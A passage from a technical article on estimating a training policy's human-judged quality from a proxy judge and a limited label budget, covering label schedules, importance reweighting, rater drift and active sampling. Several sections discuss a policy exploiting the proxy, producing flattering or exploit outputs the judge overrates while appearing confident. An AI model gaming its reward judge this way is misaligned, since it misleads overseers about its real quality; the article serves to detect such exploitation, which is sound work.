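| 10 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.022 |

Pooling is most precise at checkpoint 7, when the team already has six good estimates of the same policy. But the team needs information most at the jumps, where it has only 100 useful labels.

After a jump, the team also has to keep the old labels from increasing the error. If the first jump were only 2, averaging all 800 reweighted residuals equally at checkpoint 8 would give a standard error of about 0.098, compared with 0.040 for the 100 fresh labels alone. Equal averaging would stay worse until there were more than 5,000 old labels. Agarwal and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments. Dropping badly matched data could reduce the variance substantially when there was little of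 it, but became a mistake as the data grew more plentiful or better matched.

The triggered schedule's standard error of 0.022 depends on the team knowing in advance how many times the trigger would fire. If the team had prepared to relabel at every checkpoint, it would have bought batches of 100, ended with the same 0.040 as the fresh-only schedule and left 700 labels unspent. If it had prepared for one jump, it would have bought two batches of 500 and had nothing left for checkpoints 9 and 10. The pacing rule does well here without that knowledge. With an initial batch of 250 and an expected one-in-three chance of firing, it buys 450 labels at checkpoint 8 and 225 at checkpoint 9. The standard errors are 0.025 for the first seven checkpoints, 0.019 for the eighth and 0.027 for the last two.

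*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a regular schedule with two triggers when a classifier could be retrained only 5, 10 or 20 times per data stream. If the classifier stayed frozen between retrainings, the regular schedule beat both triggers on synthetic data by 8.6 to 16 percentage points after abrupt or gradual drift. A trigger based on the error rate spent most of its budget on noise before the drift began. The other trigger, a statistical drift detector called ADWIN, missed gradual drift and left much of its budget unspent. The triggers did better than the regular schedule only when the data kept switching between two states.

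Those triggers had the correct answer for every case without using any of the budget, so a labelling team's trigger would have less information. Dasari's simulator also blocked a new retraining while another was in progress, which could halve the number of retrainings. A labelling team faces a similar limit if its raters take longer than the gap between checkpoints. However, the experiments measured how well a linear classifier kept up with changing data, so the sizes of the differences don't apply to estimates of quality.

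### A change in human judgement

Now suppose the policy doesn't change, but just before checkpoint 6 the raters become stricter, and their acceptance rate for the same outputs falls by 10 percentage points. Every importance weight is still 1, so the old labels appear as reliable as new ones, but they overstate quality by 0.10 under the current standard.

| Schedule | Bias at checkpoint 6 | Bias at checkpoint 10 | Reported standard error, checkpoints 6 and 10 |
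|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels only | 0 | 0 | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Fresh plus reweighted labels | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.016 and 0.013 |
| Triggered by ESS, first batch of 250 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.025 and 0.025 |

The ESS trigger never fires, so the bias lasts for the rest of the run and 750 labels go unused. With pooling, fresh labels gradually dilute the old ones, but at the end of the run the bias is still about four times the reported standard error. The bias would fade sooner if the policy kept moving, because reweighting gives older labels less weight. At a steady shift of 0.4, the bias would be 0.063 at checkpoint 6, 0.032 at checkpoint 7 and 0.012 at checkpoint 8.

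Fresh labels reflect the change immediately, but the team may not notice it at once. Comparing checkpoints 5 and 6 detects a fall of 0.1 only 42% of the time, while comparing the first five checkpoints with the last five detects it 98% of the time.

Even then, the team would see measured quality fall and might blame training. Having current raters re-rate old outputs would reveal the cause, but the team would need about 125 re-ratings for an 80% chance of detecting the shift if the changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4.

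A check that is too small can point to the wrong cause. In *Who Drifted*, when Li used 50 human-labelled outputs and one re-scoring per 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs where only the AI judge had changed. With 200 outputs and one re-scoring per five items, it never made this error. Li notes that the labelled set needs periodic refreshing if the human standard changes.

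The team can reuse old labels without carrying the old standard forward by fitting a predictor to them and correcting it with only fresh labels. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) uses the same idea, borrowed from survey sampling, to estimate a policy's value when rewards change over time. Here, the predictor could use the proxy score, length and topic, and the team would add its mean residual on the 100 fresh labels to its average prediction. If raters become stricter by 0.1, the fresh residuals and the estimate both fall by 0.1. This method reduces the standard error less than pooling does, because old labels help only by making the residuals less variable. If they reduced the standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.35, the standard error would fall from 0.040 to 0.035.

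### Sixty labels at every checkpoint and 400 in reserve

A mixed design avoids relying on a single assumption about how the run will change. For example, the team could collect 60 fresh labels at every checkpoint, combine them with reweighted older ones, and hold 400 in reserve. It would draw on the reserve when labels from the previous checkpoint have lost more than half their value, or when the fresh residuals differ significantly from the older ones. It would use any remaining labels at the final checkpoint.

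| Situation | Mixed | Fresh labels only | Fresh plus reweighted labels | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 0.4, checkpoints 6 to 9 | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.025 to 0.035 |
| Shift of 0.4, final checkpoint | 0.017 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Shift of 0.8, checkpoints 6 to 9 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.028 to 0.039 |
| Shift of 0.8, final checkpoint | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| The two jumps, checkpoints 8 and 9 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.022 |

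The figures for the jumps apply only if the team uses 200 reserve labels on each. The schedule is weakest at the first checkpoint, where 60 labels give a standard error of 0.052.

After that, the mixed design beats fresh labels alone if the policy moves slowly or in a few jumps. Without the reserve, the two break even at a steady shift of about 0.76. At a steady shift of 2, the movement trigger fires at every checkpoint. If the team spreads the reserve evenly, the mixed design gives almost the same error as fresh labels alone. If the team instead spends 200 labels at each of the first two firings, the error at the other checkpoints is about 0.051.

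Compared with pooling, the mixed design is somewhat less precise during steady movement but more precise at the jumps and at the final checkpoint. It suits a team that mainly wants to know whether a sudden change did damage, or how good the release version is. A team that wants a precise curve over the whole run would do better to use the 400 labels as training proceeds.

The triggered schedule is still better at jumps if the team knows how many there will be. With one jump, it provides 500 labels at that checkpoint, compared with 460 for the mixed design. With three, it provides 250 at each, compared with 193. The mixed design is better when the number of jumps is uncertain, because every checkpoint gets at least 60 fresh labels even if the trigger fails or the reserve runs out.

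The 60 fresh labels at each checkpoint can also detect a change in judgement, which the ESS trigger can't, but they don't detect it quickly. At checkpoint 6, a single test of the 60 fresh residuals against the 300 older ones has a 42% chance of detecting the 0.1 shift. Adding the fresh labels from checkpoint 7 raises the chance to 64%, and adding those from checkpoint 8 raises it to 76%. Repeated testing would require a stricter threshold, which would lower these chances. If the team misses the change at checkpoint 6, the pooled estimate is too high by about 0.08, so the team should also report the estimate from the 60 fresh labels alone. If the test is significant, 200 reserve labels give a new estimate with a standard error of 0.028. Landesberg and Narayan's protocol is similar in that the team recalibrates or declines to report a level if the mean residual fails the test.

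An experiment on a different problem, choosing between fixed classifiers, supports mixing regular checks with extra labels. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* tested a method that reserves labels for periodic checks and requests more after surprising results. After an abrupt change in the correct answers, this method was 9.5 percentage points more accurate than one that only discounted old labels, with the same limit of 120 labels. It returned to the best choice within ten batches in 92% of simulated streams after an abrupt change and in 80% after a gradual one. In stable periods, its accuracy was only 0.12 points below that of the strongest fixed rule.

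*MLDemon* (2021) also combines two sources, using unlabelled data and a small number of expert labels to estimate a deployed model's current performance. It then determines when to collect more labels within a budget. It was designed for cases where the incoming data may change, so it doesn't show which schedule is best when training changes the model.

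## Which outputs should be sent to humans, and is the proxy's uncertainty a good guide?

So far, the team has labelled a random sample of each checkpoint's outputs. It could instead label more of the outputs that the proxy probably misjudges, since a label that confirms an accurate score adds little information. A plain average of the residuals on those outputs would exaggerate the proxy's error, so the estimate has to correct for how the team chose the outputs.

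### Labelling in proportion to the expected error

Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès developed such a correction in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024). The team gives each output a labelling probability π, which can depend on anything it knows before the label arrives, such as the prompt, the text or the proxy score. A separate random draw then decides whether a human labels that output. The estimate is

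estimated gold quality = (1/N) × [sum of all N proxy scores + sum of (residual / π) over the labelled outputs].

The estimate divides each labelled output's residual by that output's labelling probability, so a residual with a 1% probability counts 100 times. On average, this division cancels the effect of the selection, so the estimate is unbiased however poorly the team chose the probabilities, as long as none is zero.

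The probabilities do affect the variance. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give it as

variance = (1/N) × {Var(human label) + average of [residual² × (1/π − 1)]}.

Let e be the root mean square of the residual for outputs of a given kind. The best π is proportional to e, by the same reasoning as for dividing labels between checkpoints.

Suppose the proxy errs by 0.2 on 90% of a checkpoint's 10,000 outputs and by 1 on the other 10%, and the team has a budget of 100 labels. With uniform sampling, every output has a 1% chance of being labeled. The mean squared residual is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.136, and the standard error is √(0.136/100) = 0.037. The standard error is lowest when the team labels the outputs with an error of 1 five times as often as the rest, 3.6% of them against 0.7%. It is then the average size of the error divided by √100,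 or 0.28/10 = 0.028.

Suppose the proxy is most confident about the outputs it misjudges most. Because the team trusts that confidence, it has humans label those outputs at a fifth of the rate of the others.

| Rule | Labels on badly misjudged outputs | Standard error | Equivalent number of uniform labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 | 0.037 | 100 |
| Best rule | 36 | 0.028 | 173 |
| Misled by a confident proxy | 2 | 0.070 | 28 |

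The misled rule loses much more than the best rule gains. On average, only about two of its labels fall on the 1,000 misjudged outputs, and each of those labels moves the estimate by 0.046. In 11% of samples, none of these outputs is labeled. If the proxy overrates all of them, the estimate in those samples is about 0.10 too high, with a reported standard error of only about 0.02.

The number of labels also varies when a separate random draw decides whether each output is labeled. If the average is 100 labels, the standard deviation is about 10, so a team with a strict budget should keep a few labels in reserve or fix the number it takes from each group of outputs.

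### How much is there to gain?

When the team labels only a small fraction of the outputs,

variance under the best rule / variance under uniform sampling = (average e)² / (average e²) = 1 / (1 + CV²),

where CV is the coefficient of variation of e across outputs. If the proxy is about equally unreliable everywhere, choosing outputs gains nothing. The running example's yes/no judge is such a case. When half the outputs are good, its verdict is wrong 20% of the time whether it passes an output or fails it.

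A graded judge can provide more information. Suppose its score s is the true probability that a person would accept the output, so e = √(s(1 − s)). If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best rule needs 7% fewer labels than uniform sampling. If half the outputs score 0.98 or 0.02 and the other half score 0.5, it needs 24% fewer. Pass/fail labels limit the possible gain because the error can't be larger than 1. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a more accurate proxy leaves less variation in its errors to exploit.

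The measure of uncertainty also matters. For pass/fail labels, Zrnic and Candès used twice the smaller of s and 1 − s, which falls much faster than √(s(1 − s)) as the proxy becomes confident. In the last example, outputs scored 0.98 would be one twenty-fifth as likely to be labelled as those scored 0.5, when the best ratio is more than a quarter. The variance would be 43% higher than with uniform sampling, even though the proxy's probabilities are exactly right. They also recommended mixing their rule with uniform sampling, and an equal mixture brings the variance in this example to within about 1% of the best possible.

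### Why an exploited proxy is confident where it is wrong

When a judge's score s is its estimated probability that a person would accept an output, s determines both the reward and the judge's confidence. Above 0.5, any increase in s lowers the uncertainty, s(1 − s). As training raises the scores, the policy's outputs therefore look less and less worth labelling, whether or not they have improved.

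Suppose the proxy scores an ordinary output at 0.7 and an exploit that nobody would accept at 0.98. If the labelling probability is proportional to the uncertainty √(s(1 − s)), which is 0.46 for the ordinary output and 0.14 for the exploit, the exploit is less than a third as likely to be labelled. If the probability is instead proportional to the smaller of s and 1 − s, the exploit is one fifteenth as likely. The ratio of one fifth in the table above lies between these two.

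Many reward models produce a score without a probability, so the team has to predict the size of the error in some other way, such as by fitting an error model to the residuals from earlier checkpoints. That model will work for kinds of output that people have already labelled, but it has no examples of a new exploit. If the exploit resembles outputs that the proxy used to score accurately, the error model will predict a small error, and the team will be unlikely to collect the labels needed to correct the model.

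None of the experiments described below tested a policy that had been trained against the proxy used to choose which outputs humans label. They show that uncertainty scores can be poor even without that optimization pressure, so results from fixed datasets probably overstate how well active sampling would work when a policy is trained against the proxy.

### Disagreement, novelty and very high scores

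A second judge can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the team flags outputs on which the two judges disagree, and this catches 60% of the badly misjudged outputs in the example along with 5% of the others. With the best labelling rates for flagged and unflagged outputs, the standard error is 0.034. This achieves about a third of the reduction in standard error that the best rule achieves over uniform sampling, and it saves 16% of the labels.

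Disagreement between judges does not reveal errors that they share. Two judges built from the same base model may both overrate flattery, and then they will both give a high score to a flattering answer that people reject. If the reward is the average of several judges' scores, training also pushes the policy towards outputs that all of them score highly. It therefore makes sense to keep at least one judge out of the reward and use it only to choose outputs for labelling.

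*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for monitoring medical AI with several predictors that differ in cost. For each case, the method chooses which predictors to consult, how to weight them and the probability of asking a clinician for a label. That probability is proportional to the error expected to remain after combining the predictions. The method estimates this error from an initial set of fully labelled cases, so it doesn't need the predictors' stated confidence. On synthetic data and three healthcare tasks, its confidence intervals were 10% to 40% narrower than those from active sampling with one predictor, at budgets where the choice of predictors mattered. A team using the method during training would have to refresh the initial labels as the model changed.

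Novelty is useful for a different reason. It tells the team where its old labels are missing, and the importance weight already measures this. In the unseen-exploit example, exploit outputs have a weight of 2,000 and all others have a weight of 0.8. Suppose the team has 80 old labels and buys 20 new ones. When it chose the new outputs at random and pooled everything, the standard error was 0.064. If it instead uses the old labels for the ordinary 80% of outputs and buys all 20 new labels on the novel 20%, the variance is

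0.8² × 0.16/80 + 0.2² × 0.16/20 = 0.0016,

which gives a standard error of 0.040. A hundred fresh labels on randomly chosen outputs would give 0.045.

This calculation assumes that raters still judge ordinary outputs as before and that the mix of ordinary outputs hasn't changed. The team should collect a few fresh labels on ordinary outputs to check both assumptions. Novelty is also an imperfect guide to error, because the proxy can score a novel output correctly, and an old exploit that gradually becomes more common never looks new. For long responses, the team may need to measure novelty on a summary of each output, for the same reason as with importance weights.

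Training pushes the policy toward very high scores, so those are an obvious place to look for exploits. In the earlier case, 28% of the new policy's outputs score high, including the 20% that use an exploit, which the proxy overrates by 0.5. The best rule labels high-scoring outputs about 1.5 times as often as the rest, but this lowers the variance of the overall estimate by only 3%. Most of the variance comes from ordinary scatter in the residuals, which has a standard deviation of 0.4 and affects both groups.

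Labels on high-scoring outputs are much more useful for detecting a change in the residual. The mean residual of these outputs was −0.10 under the old policy and is −0.36 under the new one. If the team knows the old value well, it needs about 25 labels on high-scoring outputs for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting the smaller change in the overall mean, from −0.01 to −0.10, takes about 190 labels on randomly chosen outputs. A team that wants an early warning therefore has good reason to sample high-scoring outputs more heavily, even though this adds little precision.

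### A minimum labelling probability

The simplest protection against a misleading signal is to assign some of the labels uniformly at random. If half the labels are assigned this way, every output has at least half the chance of being labelled that it would have under fully uniform sampling. The leading term of the variance is then at most twice that of uniform sampling, so the standard error is at most about 41% larger, however bad the signal is.

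In the 100-label example, mixing a sampling rule half-and-half with uniform sampling adds little error when the signal is good and avoids most of the loss when it is bad. The mixture raises the best rule's standard error from 0.028 to 0.029 and lowers the misled rule's from 0.070 to 0.045, which is still worse than the 0.037 from uniform sampling alone.

Li and colleagues tried to choose the mixture from data. They considered rules ranging from the original active rule to uniform sampling, all with the same expected number of labels. They used an estimate of each output's squared error to calculate the variance for each rule, then picked the rule with the lowest variance. If the error estimate becomes accurate as the data grow, the chosen rule does at least as well in large samples as both the original active rule and uniform sampling.

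If the team sets its labelling probabilities in proportion to the estimated errors and then uses the same estimates to choose the mixture, it will always end up with the original rule, because that rule is optimal for those estimates. Li and colleagues deal with this by minimising the worst variance over a range of possible mistakes in the estimates. For their default range, this is the same as adding a penalty proportional to √(Σ 1/π²), which grows large when labelling probabilities are very small and so pushes the choice towards uniform sampling. They set the size of the range by cross-validation on the labelled data.

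The team tested the method on a Pew survey taken after the 2020 US election, estimating how many people approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. They labelled an initial batch, which counted towards the budget, and fitted the error estimates to it. When this batch was small, active sampling had a much higher variance than uniform sampling, and it did better only as the batch grew. The robust method did at least as well as both at every batch size. A regression of income on age in Californian census data gave similar results.

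A third set of tests used GPT-4o's labels for political bias, politeness and misinformation in text, and its stated confidence in them. Active sampling often gave wide intervals because GPT-4o was overconfident and some texts had a very small probability of being sent for human labelling. The robust method was almost never worse than uniform sampling and was sometimes much better.

This evidence supports mixing, but the guarantee is weaker for a checkpoint with a new exploit. The guarantee holds only in large samples, and only if the error estimates become accurate for every kind of output. Cross-validation can't detect an error that never appears in the labelled data.

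Li and colleagues recommend combining the active rule with uniform sampling in a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities and gave the best results on the Pew data. For a policy trained against the proxy, a simple average is safer because it guarantees every output a minimum probability, which the geometric mixture does not. If the active rule gives an output one ten-thousandth of its uniform probability, the simple average gives it at least half its uniform probability, whereas an equal geometric mixture gives it only about a hundredth.

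### Results from language-model evaluation

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested active sampling while accounting for the cost of the proxy. Their rule makes the labelling probability proportional to the expected error up to a threshold and labels every output above it. In the 100-label example, the highest probability is 3.6%, so the threshold would make no difference. It matters when labels are cheap or a few outputs are extremely uncertain.

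One test used 1,073 comparisons of answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The expensive rating was the majority verdict of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash evaluations, and the proxy was a small Gemma model trained on comparisons between other systems. To estimate the win rate with a typical error of 0.05, the active rule needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone required. Most of that saving came from the proxy, since using it with labelling at a fixed rate did nearly as well. The active rule had a clear advantage only after the researchers restricted the test to the quarters of comparisons with the lowest and highest estimated uncertainty.

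A second test used human labels of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a cited document. The active rule again did only slightly better than the fixed rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues see room for improvement because a rule that knew the proxy's true errors often did much better. But this comparison overstates the possible improvement, since the ideal rule used the actual error on each output, which depends on the label itself. When raters might disagree about whether an output passes, no signal available before labeling could match that rule.

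Active testing, a related approach, estimates a model's performance on questions whose correct answers are expensive to obtain. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a second language model, called a surrogate, to predict the answers. They labelled questions more often when the surrogate's predictions differed from those of the model under test, and reweighted the labelled losses to keep the estimate unbiased. In the main experiment, versions of Llama 2 classified text from four datasets, including film reviews and financial news. The error of the estimated loss was 32% lower than with uniform sampling, taking the median over datasets, models and budgets of up to 400 labels.

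The surrogate could be a tenth the size of the model it was used to test. On a harder set of multiple-choice questions, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model was a particularly good surrogate for the Llama models, which supports choosing a judge from a different model family. But the researchers measured logarithmic loss, which can become very large on a single confident mistake, so there was more variation to exploit than with pass/fail labels. They also reported the median squared error over repeated runs, which can hide rare but large errors. Such errors are the main danger when a few labels carry very large weights.

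Active sampling failed in one of their tests, where a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the choice of film reviews, because some of the reviews were mislabelled. Of the 45 reviews with the highest model loss, 75% had the wrong label, and the problem disappeared after the researchers removed high-loss reviews. Human raters also make mistakes, and a mistake distorts the estimate most when the output had a small probability of being labelled. A second rating is therefore worth buying when a single label would noticeably change the estimate.

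In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later adapted the reweighting method to models that write out their answers. The method failed to beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks, and replacing token-level uncertainty with uncertainty about the meaning of the answers didn't help. They attribute the failure to overconfident models and to the extreme individual weights that result when the surrogate assigns an answer high confidence and the tested model doesn't. Their use of mean squared error, which counts rare large misses in full, may also explain part of the difference from Berrada and colleagues' results.

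Their own method divides the questions into groups instead. A small model answers each question ten times, and the spread of its answers measures the uncertainty. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest form four groups of equal size. The number of labels for each group is proportional to

number of questions × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75),

where p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. Within each group the team labels a random sample, then averages the group results in proportion to their size.

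This method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same error, 22.9% fewer on average. On MMLU-Redux, a set of academic questions, it needed 144 labels where uniform sampling needed 200. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 instead of 30.

The constant 0.75 makes the method cautious. Since √(p(1 − p)) is never more than 0.5, the labelling rate in one group can be at most two-thirds higher than in another, so even groups where the small model is completely consistent get plenty of labels. In a further test on MMLU-Redux, grouping alone lowered the mean squared error by about 9%, and adding unequal rates raised the reduction to 16%. Allocating labels by the true spread in each group would have given 17%.

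A team could group its outputs in a similar way, using the judge's uncertainty, disagreement with a second judge and very high scores. Grouping also fixes the number of labels in advance and removes the effect of any constant error within a group. But all four benchmarks had answers that a program could check, and Liu and colleagues leave open-ended answers to future work. They also estimated accuracy directly from the labels, whereas a team that subtracts a proxy score has already removed some of the variation, so its saving could be smaller or larger than 22.9%.

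### Learning the labelling rule

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* uses the uncertainty score more flexibly, by learning a smooth curve that converts it into a labelling probability. The curve doesn't have to be a straight line, so a few badly estimated uncertainties have less influence. The paper tested OPAL on 19,596 chest X-rays, comparing how common an enlarged heart was in patients under and over 40. OPAL's labels were as informative as nearly three times as many labels used without predictions. OPAL also did better than both uniform sampling with predictions and a mixture of uniform and uncertainty-based sampling.

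The target there was an odds ratio between two groups of very different sizes, so some of the gain probably came from giving the smaller group more labels. The basic version of OPAL also calculates the expected error from the classifier's own probability. A smoother curve can reduce the damage from noisy uncertainty scores, but it can't help if those scores are systematically low for an exploit.

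*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) picks each new case from everything still unlabelled and updates both the predictions and the labelling rule after each answer. Earlier sequential methods go through the cases in a fixed order and decide on each one once, so a skipped case can't get a label later. The new method suits a team that has already generated and scored 10,000 outputs. On eight datasets, it was more efficient than the fixed-order method in the vast majority of settings. Comparisons with uniform sampling were mixed, and the extra adaptation sometimes made the estimates less precise. The method's main theorem also requires every remaining case to have a minimum probability of being picked at each draw.

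### When uniform sampling does just as well

Sfyraki and Wang tested whether the uncertainty score helped by rerunning Zrnic and Candès's code on the post-election survey with different mixtures of uncertainty-based and uniform sampling. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the recommended equal mixture. They found a similar pattern with politeness ratings, wine reviews and synthetic data.

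They then compared the equal mixture with a rule that sets the labelling probability without looking at the current item. After each item, the rule adjusts this probability using estimates of past errors, up to a maximum set by the budget. The probability quickly reached that maximum and stayed there, so the rule amounted to uniform sampling. Over 50 trials on each dataset, with 15% to 40% of items labelled, its intervals were about as wide as the mixture's and slightly narrower on two of the four datasets.

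Both rules did better than a baseline that Sfyraki and Wang call uniform sampling, even though the rule that ignored the current item was almost uniform itself. That rule's advantage must have come mainly from a better predictor, because both rules retrained their predictors as labels arrived, while the baseline kept the same one throughout.

Their theory covers less than the experiments might suggest. One theorem bounds the error of the estimate at every step and applies to any labelling rule with bounded terms, but it doesn't show which rule is best. The result in favour of uniform sampling applies only to rules that set the probability before seeing the current item. Every item that might come next then has the same probability p, and the part of the variance that depends on labelling is

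expected squared residual / p.

This always falls as p rises, so the best choice is the largest p allowed, even when we know how wrong the proxy has been in the past.

The theorem doesn't cover rules that look at the current output, which can label the difficult 10% more often than the easy 90%. In the 100-label example, a rule that ignores the output can't do better than 0.037, while one that uses accurate error estimates reaches 0.028. The theorem also limits the labeling probability separately at each step, so it doesn't show that a team with one total budget should use the same rate throughout a run. That team could save labels for later checkpoints with larger errors.

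The experiments are the stronger argument for uniform sampling. Uncertainty can still help, since Li and colleagues improved on uniform sampling with data from the same Pew survey after fitting the mixture to an initial batch of labels. The two studies used different predictors and collected labels differently. Together they suggest that the gain is modest even on fixed data and easily disappears when the uncertainty score is poor. When the policy is learning to exploit the proxy, uniform sampling is the sensible default, with extra labels for outputs that score high, are novel or are scored differently by a judge outside the reward.

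### Records for reusing chosen labels

A team that wants to use these labels at later checkpoints needs to store the labelling probability of every labelled output. Without these probabilities, the team can't reweight the labels, and their plain average can be far from the true mean residual. Suppose the proxy overrates each of the 10% of outputs it badly misjudges by 1, and its other errors cancel, so the true mean residual is −0.10. Under the best rule, 36 of the 100 labels fall on badly misjudged outputs, and the plain average is −0.36. Under the misled rule, only two do, and the plain average is −0.02.

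At a later checkpoint, each old label needs a correction for the way the team chose it and another for the change in the policy:

mean residual at the new checkpoint = (1/N) × sum of (importance weight × residual / π) over the old labelled outputs.

N here is the number of outputs from which the team drew the old sample. If the share of badly misjudged outputs doubles from 10% to 20%, 100 old labels chosen uniformly give a standard error of 0.065. Labels chosen by the best rule give 0.039, because many of them are already on the kind of output that became more common. Labels chosen by the misled rule give 0.137. The best rule's old labels also give a smaller error than 100 fresh uniform labels, which would give 0.048, but only because the proxy's errors stayed among the kinds of output the team had chosen to label heavily. If a new exploit appears among outputs with low labelling probabilities,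 the old labels will contain fewer examples of it than a uniform sample would.

The team has to save each output's selection probability when it draws the output. A later version of the proxy would give the same output a different uncertainty, so recalculating the probability would give the wrong correction. If the selection rule changes as labels arrive, an output's probability can depend on earlier labels but not on its own label. For methods that pick one output at a time from the remaining pool, the team should record the order of the draws, the pool at each draw and the chosen output's probability in that draw. Wu and colleagues' estimator uses these per-draw probabilities, which differ from an output's overall chance of being labeled.

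The unlabelled outputs and their proxy scores are worth keeping because the team needs them to calculate the original estimate, rescore the pool if the proxy changes and label more outputs from the same checkpoint later. Importance weighting also requires the output probabilities and sampling settings. Keeping the rating instructions and the date of each label helps distinguish a change in the model from a change in human standards.

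Some labels come from outputs that had no known probability of being selected, such as those an engineer found suspicious or a user complained about. The team can use these labels to identify an exploit or retrain the proxy, but it should mark them and leave them out of every estimate of gold quality.
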